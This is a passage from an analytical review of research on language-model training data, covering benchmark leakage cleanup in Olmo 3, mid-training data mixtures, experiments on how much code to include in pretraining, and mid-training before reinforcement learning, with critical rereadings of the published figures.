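Much of the leaked benchmark material was in FLAN and Nemotron, and many leaks were exact copies inside a template. In matched 100-billion-token anneals, removing the leaks substantially lowered scores on SQuAD, DROP and a version of MATH. The DROP score may have fallen partly because the model had less practice with similar questions, since Ai2 removed more than 60,000 of that benchmark's training questions.

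Other scores barely changed. With either version of the data, the model solved almost none of a set of hard LeetCode programming problems and answered nearly all of SQuAD's multiple-choice questions. Leaks are hard to detect from scores when a test is far too hard or too easy for the model.

GSM8K was the odd case because the model did better after Ai2 removed the leaked copies. Marin's developers had seen the same thing in their own 32-billion-parameter model and attributed it to the format of the copies. A model that had learned that format might use it during the test, when the scoring program requires a different one. This explanation is plausible because the failure with chat markers shows that formatting alone can lower a GSM8K score substantially.

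Like Marin's search for shared word sequences, this kind of cleaning can miss paraphrased questions. That limitation matters here because more than half of the mixture is synthetic. Ai2 also concentrated on the later stages, citing evidence that models memorise most strongly near the end of training. Copies may therefore remain in the pretraining data.

### Steerling-8B's four mixtures

Guide Labs, which builds interpretable models, faced a similar choice with Steerling-8B. This 8-billion-parameter model learns to fill in hidden tokens instead of always predicting the next one. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) reports that pretraining on 1.2 trillion tokens left it weak in mathematics and code. Guide Labs tested four 10-billion-token mixtures, starting each run from the final pretraining checkpoint. The average below covers seven benchmarks.

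| Mixture | GSM8K | MMLU | HumanEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before mid-training | 14.0 | 29.8 | 4.9 | 32.1 |
| Half mathematics, half web text | 44.1 | 37.6 | 3.7 | 37.9 |
| Balanced, about a fifth mathematics | 32.8 | 41.6 | 3.7 | 37.1 |
| Balanced with a tenth code | 32.8 | 41.6 | 5.5 | 37.6 |
| Code only | 8.6 | 30.3 | 6.1 | 30.1 |

The results broadly agree with Olmo 3's. Extra mathematics gave the highest GSM8K score, while the more varied mixtures did better on MMLU. Guide Labs chose the mixture with 10% code because it was the only one to improve all seven scores. This is a weak basis for the choice, because the HumanEval improvement from 4.9 to 5.5 means the model solved nine of the 164 problems instead of eight.

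The two balanced mixtures have identical scores on GSM8K, MMLU and HellaSwag to three decimal places. Separate training runs would rarely agree so closely, so one row may contain figures copied from the other.

Guide Labs also changed how many tokens it hid in each passage during training. Late in pretraining it hid most of them, and for mid-training it varied the proportion evenly. On the mixture with 10% code, the new method gave an MMLU score of 41.6, while hiding most tokens gave 28.0, below the model's score before mid-training. Data alone therefore can't explain the recovery on MMLU.

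For the final run of 150 billion tokens, Guide Labs doubled the share of code to a fifth and roughly halved the share of mathematics. The MBPP score rose to 11.0, from only 1.2 in the short test. Either the longer run or the extra code could explain the gain, but almost nothing in the short test suggested it was possible.

### Is there a best share for each kind of reasoning?

Most of these experiments compare only a few mixtures, but in *Everything in Moderation*, Xu and Zheng (2026) compared 30, each with five random seeds. They mid-trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 1.5 billion tokens, varying the shares of five kinds of puzzle and keeping the rest of the data the same. The five kinds were ciphers, invented mathematical operations, formal logic, counterfactual reasoning and constraint puzzles. A program generated and solved the puzzles, so the answers were reliable.

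For every kind of puzzle, accuracy was highest when that kind made up between 10 and 40% of the puzzle data. Curves fitted to the results peak at 9.9% for ciphers and 35.1% for constraint puzzles, with the others in between. The model solved 38% of the cipher problems when ciphers made up 72% of the puzzle data, and 51% when every kind had an equal share.

The peak shares total about 102%, so they can't all be used in one mixture. Raising one share also lowers others, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of a single kind of data. The result differs from those for Olmo 3 and Steerling-8B, where the mixtures richest in mathematics did best on mathematics. Those collections were more varied than this experiment's puzzles, which were generated from 25 rules per subject, and extra data may stop helping sooner when it offers little new.

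When Xu and Zheng left counterfactual puzzles out of the mid-training data, accuracy on those puzzles fell from 83.6% before mid-training to 45.6% afterward. The missing puzzles may not be the specific cause, because accuracy fell further, to 29.2%, when they replaced all the puzzle data with educational web text. Continued training on other material can apparently disrupt an existing skill.

Xu and Zheng then asked whether later "alignment", by which they mean ordinary supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning rather than training in values, could repair a poor allocation. They briefly fine-tuned 24 of the models on data that favoured the neglected subjects. Scores rose by 4.3 points on average, but by their five-point criterion, none of the 240 gaps between pairs of subjects closed. Fine-tuning on equal shares of each subject did no better.

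That finding is weaker than it sounds. Some gaps reflect how hard the puzzles are: the original model already solved 83.6% of the counterfactual problems but only 3.6% of the constraint puzzles. The corrective method could also shift the difference between two subjects by only about 7 points.

In this experiment, a fuller round of fine-tuning repaired the overall score, which a small amount of corrective training had not done. After mid-training, the model with 72% ciphers scored 36.6% overall, against 56.3% for the balanced one. After the same fine-tuning, both scored 64.8%, and they remained almost equal after reinforcement learning. Differences between subjects persisted, and the balanced model was still ahead in logic. Xu and Zheng therefore limit their claim to the procedures they tested.

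## Experiments that vary the share of code

Researchers have studied code more closely than any other single ingredient of pretraining data. Developers include it even in models not meant mainly for programming, partly because many believe it teaches step-by-step reasoning that helps in other subjects. Meta raised the share of code from 4.5% for Llama 2 to 17% for Llama 3, according to *To Code, or Not To Code?* (Aryabumi, Su and colleagues, 2024). Open mixes tend to have less code than Llama 3's. Code makes up about 7% of Olmo 3's pretraining mix and 12% of the most code-heavy of the four mixtures in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026).

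### How code could teach reasoning

In 2022, Fu, Peng and Khot speculated that training on code explained part of the improvement between two generations of OpenAI's GPT-3 models (recounted in Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2024, *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*). Fu, Peng and Khot thought code had helped the models write out intermediate steps and connect distant parts of a text. They could not test this because OpenAI had not published its training data.

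Code may improve reasoning by giving a model practice in tracking explicit state and long dependencies. For example, a program that averages a list of numbers might set `total = 0`, add each number to `total` in a loop, and then divide by the count. To predict the last line, a model has to work out what `total` holds, even if the line that created it is far above. Ma, Yu and colleagues (2023) suggest this mechanism in *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* and compare the order of a program's statements to the steps of a written argument. Larger programs also divide a problem into functions and reuse them, which may teach a model to break problems into parts.

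Other explanations concern the quality of code as text. One is that programmers test their work. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) lists logical consistency and low ambiguity among the properties that researchers have credited for the benefit. The survey *Code to Think, Think to Code* (2025) attributes the benefit to structured patterns that guide logical thinking.

Structured data other than code can also improve reasoning. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) reports that first training a model briefly on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that repeatedly update by a rule, improved its later scores on GSM8K and a general reasoning suite. But a model could learn to follow variables through a program without getting better at following premises through a legal argument, so the hypothesis needs to be tested outside programming.

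### The first comparisons

Ma and colleagues trained a 2.6-billion-parameter model on about 100 gigabytes of mostly Chinese text and 50 gigabytes of Python. They compared it with two existing models trained only on text.

| Test | Text only, 2.6 billion | Text only, 13 billion | Text and code, 2.6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 36.4 | 45.5 | 40.9 |
| Chinese law examination | 27.0 | 27.0 | 28.7 |
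| Science questions | 45.9 | 45.2 | 46.1 |
| Analogies | 32.2 | 35.5 | 36.1 |
| Questions about code | 47.0 | 46.9 | 50.5 |

Ma and colleagues' results are too weak to support their conclusion that code in pretraining significantly improves general reasoning. The logic scores are consistent with a test of 22 questions, so the gain over the smaller text-only model is one question. The science gain is negligible, and on one reading-comprehension test the score for overlap with the correct answer fell from 15.3 to 8.7.

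The comparison is also uneven because, as Petty and colleagues point out, the model with code trained on about 42 billion tokens and the text-only model of the same size trained on about 26.5 billion. Some of the gain may come from the extra training.

Ma and colleagues also added code during instruction tuning, which helped with programming but had mixed effects elsewhere. After tuning, the model with code in both pretraining and instruction tuning scored 27.2 on analogies, while the same-sized model with no code in either stage scored 30.5. The earlier advantage had disappeared, but it is unclear which stage was responsible because the comparison lacked a code-trained model tuned only on text.

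The order of training may matter too. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes a 1.3-billion-parameter model that trained on 400 billion tokens of code and then 150 billion of mathematics. It scored 21.9% on GSM8K and 15.3% on MATH, while a model trained on the same amounts mixed together scored 17.6% and 12.1%. The mixed version did better, however, when the models could write and run Python to solve the problems.

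### The case for a quarter code

Aryabumi and colleagues at Cohere ran a much larger set of experiments. In one, they trained six models on 200 billion tokens each, varying the share of code from 0 to 100%. Average performance on their reasoning and knowledge tests was highest at 25% code.

Most of the later advice to use about a quarter code is based on this result, but the benefit was small. Compared with the text-only model, the model trained on 25% code scored 3.4% higher on reasoning and 3.4% lower on knowledge. These are relative changes, and since reasoning scores in the study were mostly around 50, the reasoning gain was probably less than two points. At 75% code, reasoning scores stayed about as high, but knowledge scores fell by 31%. A model trained entirely on code did worse on both.

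A second experiment produced the main result, an 8.2% relative gain in reasoning. The best overall recipe in that experiment used half code and half text for 200 billion tokens, then 90% text for another 200 billion. Aryabumi and colleagues also annealed each model on 40 billion tokens of selected data, 20% of it code.

| Training before annealing | Total share of code | Reasoning before annealing | Reasoning after annealing |
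|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0% | 49.0 | 54.1 |
| Half code throughout | 50% | 51.8 | 53.2 |
| Half code, then mostly text | 30% | 53.0 | 54.9 |
| All code, then mostly text | 55% | 53.3 | 52.1 |

The 8.2% gain was measured before annealing, when the best recipe led the text-only model by 4.0 points. After annealing it led by only 0.8, and the text-only model had overtaken both models with more code. Annealing on eight billion tokens of code, together with other good data, had nearly closed the gap produced by 120 billion tokens of earlier code. In a separate test, annealing without code did not improve reasoning, so the late code probably mattered. These results fit the large share of code in mid-training mixes, but they weaken the case for a large share throughout pretraining.

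The quality of the code also mattered. Aryabumi and colleagues replaced 10% of the tokens in a code-only training set with synthetic Python problems that a program had verified. Reasoning scores rose by 9% and programming scores by 45%, relative to a model trained only on ordinary code. Among models that were then trained on text, the same data improved reasoning by only 2%. The synthetic set had only 3.2 billion tokens, so the code-only model must have seen it about six times. Because the set is proprietary, outsiders cannot check what made it useful.

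### Adding code without removing text

With a fixed training budget, every token of code displaces a token of something else. Petty and colleagues separated these effects by using two designs. If *m* is the share of code, their "competitive" design keeps the total number of tokens constant:

*N*_code = *mN*_total and *N*_text = (1 − *m*)*N*_total

Their "additive" design keeps the text constant and lengthens the run:

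*N*_total = *N*_text ÷ (1 − *m*)

The additive setting adds code to a fixed 132 billion tokens of text, so a model with a 50% share of code trains on 264 billion tokens. Petty and colleagues also trained models on the same total number of tokens using only text, to control for the longer training. All the models had 374 million parameters, and each setting was run with five random seeds.

Code helped models translate English sentences into logical formulas, for example turning a sentence about a dog seeing a ball into `see(agent = dog, theme = ball)`. The test sentences combined familiar words and structures in new ways. On the version of the test with the clearest effect, the fitted line rises by about 15 points as code goes from 0 to 100% in the competitive design, and slightly more steeply in the additive one. Petty and colleagues found that this was because the models got more of the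 relationships right, since their ability to balance brackets barely improved.

But on a similar task with English output, accuracy fell as the share of code rose. The models had to turn active sentences into passive ones, again with new combinations. This counts against the idea that code teaches a general skill of combining parts that applies to any form of language.

Scores on multiple-choice arithmetic also rose with the share of code, up to 40 to 50% in the competitive design. Scores fell on questions about general knowledge, word parts, implied meanings and reasoning in imaginary situations. They fell even when the amount of text stayed constant, so code displacing text cannot fully explain the losses.

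Petty and colleagues write that code tends to improve performance across their wider set of tasks, but the average effect was not statistically significant in the multiple-choice results they present in detail. Their statistical test supports the narrower claim that, in those results, code made the effects vary more from task to task and strengthened the largest gains.

### Removing only executable code

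The 2024 experiments counted different things as code. Aryabumi and colleagues included HTML and Markdown, a format programmers use for documentation, and some of their variants also included notebooks and forum threads. Much of this material is explanation. *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) therefore separated programs from text that mixes code with prose.

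They built a corpus of about 10 trillion tokens in seven domains. "Code" contained standalone programs, mostly from GitHub, without comments or explanations. "Code-NL" contained notebooks, question-and-answer pages, documentation and similar mixed text. The other five domains were web text, mathematics, Wikipedia, books and multilingual text. They trained mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many small sub-networks called experts.

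One model used the full corpus, one left out Code and one left out mathematics. Code-NL stayed in all three. Total training tokens also stayed the same, with the remaining domains expanded in proportion. If Code has share *p*_code, removing it changes the share of another domain *j* from *p*ⱼ to

*p*ⱼ ÷ (1 − *p*_code)

For example, if the corpus were 20% Code and 10% mathematics, removing Code would raise the share of mathematics to 12.5%, so the model would see a quarter more of it. Zhao and colleagues do not state the actual shares, so the size of this effect is unknown.

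As expected, programming scores fell sharply without Code. But in mathematics, the model with Code scored on average 14.4% lower, in relative terms, than the model without it. It scored 0.4% higher on GSM8K, but 22.6% lower on MATH and 47.2% lower on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems. Code also lowered scores by 2.1% on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, and by 2.4% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage.

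These results are direct evidence against the claim that programs improve reasoning in general. They don't show that programs damage mathematical ability, because the model without Code also received more mathematics. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that giving more of the budget to code leaves less for mathematics. Leaving out mathematics also raised the HellaSwag score, which suggests that any large specialised domain may lower scores on general tests by displacing other data.

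Zhao and colleagues say their conclusions also hold for four smaller models, two with fewer experts and two of ordinary design, but the detailed scores are less consistent. Each cell below gives the score with Code, then the score without it. The averages are plain means of the listed mathematics tests, because the published overall figures do not match the scores beside them.

| Model | MATH500 | OlympiadBench | Average of listed tests |
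|---|---|---|---|
| 32 experts | 26.4 / 33.6 | 10.2 / 9.3 | 33.8 / 35.9 |
| 16 experts | 24.0 / 27.0 | 14.2 / 10.8 | 30.4 / 31.3 |
| Ordinary, 5 billion parameters | 38.0 / 45.4 | 15.6 / 12.9 | 42.5 / 43.9 |
| Ordinary, 1 billion parameters | 22.8 / 25.6 | 4.2 / 0.6 | 24.1 / 25.4 |

Scores on MATH500, a sample of MATH, are consistently higher when Code is left out. OlympiadBench scores are higher with Code in all four models, although that benchmark showed one of the largest losses from Code in the main experiment. On average, removing Code helps by only one or two points. Some averages for other subjects are identical in the 16- and 32-expert models and seem to have been copied, so small differences in this paper deserve little weight.

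The amount of training is also unclear. The appendix lists 24,000 updates of 2,048 sequences each. Unless those sequences were extremely long, the models trained on only a small part of the 10 trillion tokens.

### Structured mathematics in place of code

Zhao and colleagues attribute the gains in earlier studies to text that combines code or mathematics with explanation. Their code experiment cannot establish this because they never removed Code-NL, but they did test a related idea within mathematics.

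They trained a classifier to distinguish 200,000 code samples from 200,000 pieces of ordinary text, then used it to find mathematical documents with code-like structure, which they call "cognitive scaffolds". Their example is a solution that sets out its subgoals, reduces the problem step by step and checks the result. Replacing some of the ordinary mathematics with these documents, while keeping the total share of mathematics constant, raised the average mathematics score by a relative 17.6%. Scores rose by 23.2% on MATH and 47.8% on OlympiadBench but fell by 6.3% on GSM8K. Programming scores fell by only about 1%.

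This is better evidence about mathematics than the removal of Code, because the amount of mathematics did not change. Still, the selected documents averaged 2,821 units of length, compared with 531 for the reference mathematical corpus, and had more derivation steps. Length, completeness or difficulty could explain the gain as well as structure could. A control group of equally long solutions without the code-like layout would help separate these explanations.

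Zhao and colleagues also found that changing the data changed which experts the models used. This confirms that the models process the material differently but doesn't explain why their answers improve.

### What survives the confounds

The value of code depends partly on what it replaces. *MobileLLM-R1* (2025) removed one pretraining source at a time and found that losing FineWeb-Edu, the educational web corpus, did the most harm across code, mathematics and general knowledge. Petty and colleagues used C4, which is much less strictly filtered, whereas Zhao and colleagues compared code with a carefully selected corpus that included mathematics. Code may look less valuable in newer experiments partly because the data it replaces has improved. The gains on logical formulas are harder to attribute to displacement, since models trained with code matched or beat models trained on the same amount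 of text alone.

A more serious problem for the claim that programs themselves teach reasoning is that code data also contains prose. When Aryabumi and colleagues replaced some ordinary code with markup, reasoning performance rose by 2.8% and programming performance fell by 15.7%. Replacing some of the code with notebooks, forum threads and GitHub discussions instead raised reasoning by 6.3% and lowered programming by 9.4%. This supports the view of Zhao and colleagues that explanations near code account for some of the benefit. Influence studies have the same problem. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) finds that code is heavily represented among influential documents but leaves open why it matters.

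Training on written reasoning about code can also improve mathematics and science scores. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), fine-tuning on long thinking traces about programming raised MATH500 from 77.8 to 95.7 and GPQA Diamond from 41.8 to 62.5. These traces contain plans, checks and corrections that a finished program usually lacks. But the model was already good at mathematics, so fine-tuning may have drawn out skills from earlier training, and the result is only weak evidence of how much raw code to include in pretraining.

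No single share of code is best for every purpose. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu, Bertsch et al., 2025) analysed 92 open models and found a trade-off between language and programming performance at 15 to 25% code. The models also differed in many other ways, so this doesn't show that the share of code caused the trade-off. Fine-tuning may also change how mixtures rank. *The Magic Correlations* (Fan, Paparas et al., 2026) compared nine mixtures of web text, code and reference material. For 1-billion-parameter models, the correlation between the mixtures' scores before and after fine-tuning averaged only 0.59.

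The evidence supports including code for programming, and probably for arithmetic and tasks with formal outputs. A moderate share seems to do little harm to scores on general language tests, while a very large one reduces the model's knowledge. There is much weaker support for the broader claim that executable code improves reasoning in ordinary language. Most of the "reasoning" tests used by Aryabumi and colleagues are short questions about common sense, reading or easy science, and few need a long chain of inference. The closest test of professional judgement in these experiments is the Chinese law examination, where Ma and colleagues found a gain of 1.7 points on multiple-choice questions after increasing the model's training data by more than 50%.

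## Mid-training existing models before reinforcement learning

In early 2025, researchers found that the same reinforcement learning improved Qwen models far more than Llama models. Both families have open weights but secret training data, so outsiders could not check whether the data explained the difference. Several groups trained Llama further on selected data and tested whether it then responded to reinforcement learning as Qwen did.

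*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy et al., 2025) compares two 3-billion-parameter base models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, trained on the game Countdown. Players combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores, but after 250 steps of identical training, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

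Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) saw the same contrast in *OctoThinker* when they trained these two models on competition mathematics. Qwen's correct answers grew steadily longer, and its scores rose on both easy and hard tests. Llama's GSM8K score fell, and it typically began with the box meant for the final answer, then repeated itself until it reached the limit of 4,096 tokens.

### Four reasoning habits

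Gandhi and colleagues looked for four habits in the models' answers: verification (checking a result), backtracking (abandoning a failed approach), setting subgoals, and backward chaining (working back from the target). Before reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama. Even a Llama model with 70 billion parameters showed them less often than the small Qwen model. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that sometimes appears in successful attempts, so it had little to strengthen in Llama.

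Gandhi and colleagues tested whether the habits caused the difference by briefly fine-tuning Llama on Countdown traces before reinforcement learning. They used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to generate traces that displayed chosen habits. After training on traces with backtracking, Llama improved about as much as Qwen. When the traces contained only placeholder tokens or no reasoning, Llama stayed at 30 to 35%, so longer answers alone did not help.

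Another set of traces showed the right habits but reached wrong answers. Llama performed as well after training on these as after training on traces with correct answers, so for Countdown, the habits mattered more than the correctness of the answers. But a failed Countdown attempt can still contain correct arithmetic and a sensible search, so this result does not show that faulty reasoning is harmless.

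The last experiment was closer to ordinary mid-training. Gandhi and colleagues found that backtracking and verification are rare even in mathematical web pages. They selected one set of OpenWebMath pages that showed the four habits and another that barely did, then had a larger Qwen model rewrite both sets as questions with reasoning and answers. Each set had 8.3 million tokens. After reinforcement learning, the Llama model trained on the first set matched Qwen, while the one trained on the second improved little.

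The same model rewrote both sets, and they had the same size and format, so this is good evidence that the content mattered. But the pages with the habits may also have contained harder problems or fuller solutions, and the only test was one number game.

### Mid-training Llama on mathematics

Wang and colleagues used far more data and a wider range of mathematics. They first mid-trained the 3-billion-parameter Llama on 20 billion tokens of various mixtures, then applied the same reinforcement learning to each resulting model. Two collections of mathematical web pages gave fairly similar scores before reinforcement learning but very different ones after it. The gains were large with MegaMath-Web-Pro, whose text a language model had cleaned up, but small with FineMath's best pages, after which the model again filled its answers with repetition.

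Replacing a tenth of the web text with short worked solutions did not help further. Long thinking traces helped but made reinforcement learning unstable, with answers suddenly growing longer and scores dropping. Adding 1% instruction data delayed this instability. Wang and colleagues largely solved it by changing the prompt and raising the answer length limit in steps from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens.

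The final models, called OctoThinker, went through two stages of mid-training. The first used 200 billion tokens at a constant learning rate. Cleaned mathematical web pages made up 72.5% of this data and general web text 10%, and the rest was code and mathematical questions. The second stage used 20 billion tokens while the learning rate fell to a tenth of its earlier value. This stage had three versions, each with 30% question-and-answer data. The answers were long reasoning traces in one version, short solutions in another and a mixture in the third. The scores below are for the 3-billion-parameter model before reinforcement learning.

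| Model | GSM8K | MATH500 | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3.2 | 30.5 | 7.4 | 10.6 |
| After the first stage | 56.0 | 22.4 | 21.7 |
| Second stage, long traces | 56.1 | 25.8 | 23.5 |
| Second stage, short solutions | 63.3 | 31.4 | 25.5 |
| Second stage, both | 64.4 | 30.8 | 27.3 |

Of the three versions, the one with long traces had the lowest average before reinforcement learning but did best afterward, roughly matching Qwen2.5. The other two finished slightly behind, mainly on the harder tests. In a separate run, checkpoints at 70 and 100 billion tokens scored about the same before reinforcement learning, but the later one improved more. A developer could not have picked the better model in either case from base-model scores alone.

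OctoThinker shows that mid-training can close the gap, but not that Qwen's advantage came from similar data. Contamination may also have raised Qwen's scores on published mathematics tests. The long traces came partly from DeepSeek's reasoning models, so Llama was learning from a stronger model as well as from better text. Wang and colleagues tested only mathematics and technical subjects, so they could not tell how 220 billion tokens of mostly mathematical data affected Llama's other abilities.

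### PRISM's three mixtures

*PRISM* (Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), an IBM study, tested mid-training on more models and subjects. The seven base models had 3 to 24 billion parameters and came from IBM's Granite, Meta's Llama, Mistral and NVIDIA's Nemotron-H families. Two combined the usual attention layers with Mamba layers, which process text in sequence. Mid-training used about 27 billion tokens per model.

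Runwal and colleagues compared three mixtures on the 8-billion-parameter Granite 3.3. The mathematics and code parts combined web documents with reasoning examples, while the science part had only reasoning examples. They kept general web text in the mixtures to preserve the models' existing knowledge.

| Mixture | Mathematics | Code | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before mid-training | 8.95 | 2.07 | 22.56 |
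| Mathematics | 36.43 | 2.81 | 17.34 |
| Mathematics and code | 44.99 | 10.71 | 19.02 |
| Mathematics, code and science | 48.75 | 10.58 | 29.12 |

Mathematical data alone quadrupled the mathematics score but lowered the score on GPQA's science questions. That fall is hard to interpret because random guessing would score 25% on GPQA's four-option questions. A score of 17% suggests that the model often failed to give a usable answer. Nemotron-H scored only 4.2% before mid-training, and a lack of scientific knowledge is even less likely to explain a score that low.

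Adding code raised the mathematics score by another 8.6 points, although the total number of tokens stayed the same. The code data included written reasoning about programming problems, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gain came from the programs or from the written reasoning.

### The effect of science data after reinforcement learning

Runwal and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning to three of the models, using data with and without science questions. The table below shows both, so each row isolates the effect of science data in mid-training on the final GPQA score.

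| Model | Reinforcement learning data | No science in mid-training | Science in mid-training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mathematics, code | 23.06 | 34.01 | 10.95 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mathematics, code, science | 24.75 | 36.03 | 11.28 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | Mathematics, code | 35.52 | 52.86 | 17.34 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | Mathematics, code, science | 35.69 | 51.52 | 15.83 |
| Mistral 7B | Mathematics, code | 29.12 | 40.91 | 11.79 |
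| Mistral 7B | Mathematics, code, science | 28.28 | 41.75 | 13.47 |

*PRISM* puts the benefit of the science data at 17 to 28 points, but these results support only 11 to 17. The larger range seems to describe how much GPQA scores rose during reinforcement learning in models already trained on science data. In their abstract for the ICML conference, Runwal and colleagues report that reinforcement learning added 17 to 20 points. Part of that gain doesn't depend on science data, since Granite's score rose by 16.5 points without any.

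The corrected effect is still large, and practice with the question format can't easily explain it. Reinforcement learning that included science questions gave Granite that practice, but the model still scored only 35.69 without science data in mid-training.

Adding science questions to the reinforcement learning data changed the overall average by less than 2 points in every case, while adding science to mid-training changed it by 3 to 6 points. Runwal and colleagues conclude that the choice of data matters most in mid-training. However, GPQA makes up a third of their average and accounts for almost all of the difference. Final mathematics scores were slightly lower for all three models when mid-training included science data. Runwal and colleagues also tried few changes to the reinforcement learning data, so their conclusion may not hold for other changes, such as much harder problems or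 new subjects.

Reinforcement learning was much less effective without mid-training. Llama and Mistral 7B stayed near zero on AIME, and Granite scored about 37 points lower in mathematics than it did with mid-training. With both stages, the three models' overall averages rose from between 7 and 11 to between 30 and 42. IBM Research's *How an extra training step can unlock AI's reasoning power* gives 29 to 42 points as the gain, but these are final scores. They are also slightly inflated because Runwal and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each run.

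Much of the mid-training data consists of solutions written by other models, which the runs without mid-training never saw. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a separate training stage is necessary. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same solutions might produce much of the same improvement. Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 also became very good at mathematics without any thinking traces before reinforcement learning.

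Runwal and colleagues also found that gains in mathematics levelled off after about 15 billion tokens. They tested this on a small Granite model without reinforcement learning afterwards, so they could have missed a delayed benefit like the one in OctoThinker.

They also claim that reinforcement learning can teach a mid-trained model to solve problems it could not solve before. Granite learned to solve some programming problems that it had failed in all 16 earlier attempts. But a model that solves a problem 3% of the time will fail 16 times in a row about 61% of the time, so Granite may have been able to solve some of these problems from the start.

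### Does mid-training preserve general ability?

Runwal and colleagues say that mid-training preserved general performance. For Granite 3.3, the average score on six general tests barely changed, but this was because gains on some tests offset losses on others.

| Test | What it tests | Before | After all three subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Choosing a plausible continuation | 83.46 | 78.12 |
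| Winogrande | Working out what a pronoun refers to | 80.35 | 74.90 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 52.24 | 46.96 |
| ARC | School science questions | 61.95 | 61.69 |
| MMLU | Knowledge of 57 subjects | 62.56 | 62.98 |
| GSM8K | Arithmetic word problems | 56.33 | 74.22 |
| Average | | 66.15 | 66.48 |

The average held up only because the score on GSM8K, a mathematics test, rose by 18 points. Excluding GSM8K, the average falls from 68.1 to 64.9. Runwal and colleagues acknowledge some of these losses but still describe general performance as broadly maintained.

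The six-test average fell for five of the seven models, even with GSM8K included. The largest model, Mistral Small with 24 billion parameters, lost 5.5 points, while Llama 3.1 gained 2.5 points. Results were better on a newer, harder set of general tests. Granite's average on these rose from 20.1 to 23.0, although about half of that gain disappears if the mathematics test is left out.

Scores on HellaSwag, Winogrande and TruthfulQA fell about as much with mathematics alone as with all three subjects. This fits Ai2's experience with Olmo 3, whose most technical mixture also did worse on general questions.

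Mid-training on short texts did even more damage to a model's ability to handle long ones. On a test of finding information in 128,000 tokens of text, Granite's score fell from 59.1 to 6.5 after training on mathematics and code. Runwal and colleagues raised it back to 42.2 by averaging the new parameters (weighted 85%) with the original ones (15%), then training for 1,000 steps on long documents.

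### How the two stages change the parameters

To compare mid-training with reinforcement learning inside the model, Runwal and colleagues measured how far each matrix of parameters *W* had moved relative to its original size:

*δ*(*W*) = ‖*W*_new − *W*_old‖ ÷ ‖*W*_old‖

For Granite 3.3, the overall figure was 0.175 for mid-training and 0.0003 for reinforcement learning. Mid-training changed over 90% of the individual parameters by more than 1%, while reinforcement learning changed about 5% by that much. Runwal and colleagues see this as evidence that the two stages work by fundamentally different mechanisms.

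Much of the contrast probably comes from the training settings. Mid-training ran for 25,000 steps at a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, and reinforcement learning ran for 1,000 steps at 5 × 10⁻⁷. With AdamW, how far parameters can move depends mainly on the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. By that measure, mid-training could move them 2,500 times as far, whereas the measured changes differed by a factor of about 580. Smaller updates would leave more parameters below the 1% threshold regardless of the mechanism.

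Including science data in mid-training mainly affected the direction in which Granite's parameters moved. They moved almost equally far with and without it, but the cosine similarity between the two sets of changes was only 0.52, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

Reinforcement learning changed similar parts of the network by similar amounts whether or not mid-training came first, but it helped the mid-trained models far more. Mid-training may prepare a model so that small changes to the network are enough to improve its reasoning. Runwal and colleagues say the cause has not yet been established.

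### Thoughts inserted into ordinary text

The experiments described so far changed both the subject and the form of the data. Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues came closer to separating the two in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026). They took general web pages and mathematical text, and had OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b insert "thoughts" between passages. A thought might explain why the next step in a derivation follows, or what a character's action in a narrative implies.

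Tan and colleagues at Meta mid-trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on this text. They then added reinforcement learning on ordinary documents, in which the model read the start of a passage, wrote its own thought and predicted how the passage continued. Another model rewarded predictions that matched the original closely enough. All versions finished with the same reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The average below covers four mathematics tests and GPQA Diamond.

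| Mid-training | Tokens | GSM8K | GPQA Diamond | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 21.7 | 23.1 | 12.0 |
| Original text | 10.5 billion | 33.4 | 21.8 | 16.5 |
| Text with thoughts | 10.5 billion | 71.6 | 30.3 | 34.8 |
| Text with thoughts, then reinforcement learning | 11 billion | 79.3 | 32.2 | 38.4 |

With the same number of tokens, adding thoughts doubled the final average. But a much larger model wrote the thoughts, so they added knowledge as well as a new form.

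The baseline was also weak. Tan and colleagues' base model scored 1.2% on GSM8K, and only 21.7% after reinforcement learning. Under different conditions, Wang and colleagues measured 55.1% for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B when the prompt included worked examples. Much of the improvement may therefore come from learning how to respond to a question without worked examples.

Qwen3 8B, which was already good at mathematics, benefited much less. Training on text with thoughts lowered its average score from 59.0 to 42.9, and training on the original text lowered it to 47.4. The extra reinforcement learning brought the model trained on text with thoughts back up to 59.5. These are plain averages of the five test scores, because the published averages for Qwen don't match those scores. Data that helps a model learn a skill can disrupt a model that already has it.

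### Several solutions to the same problem

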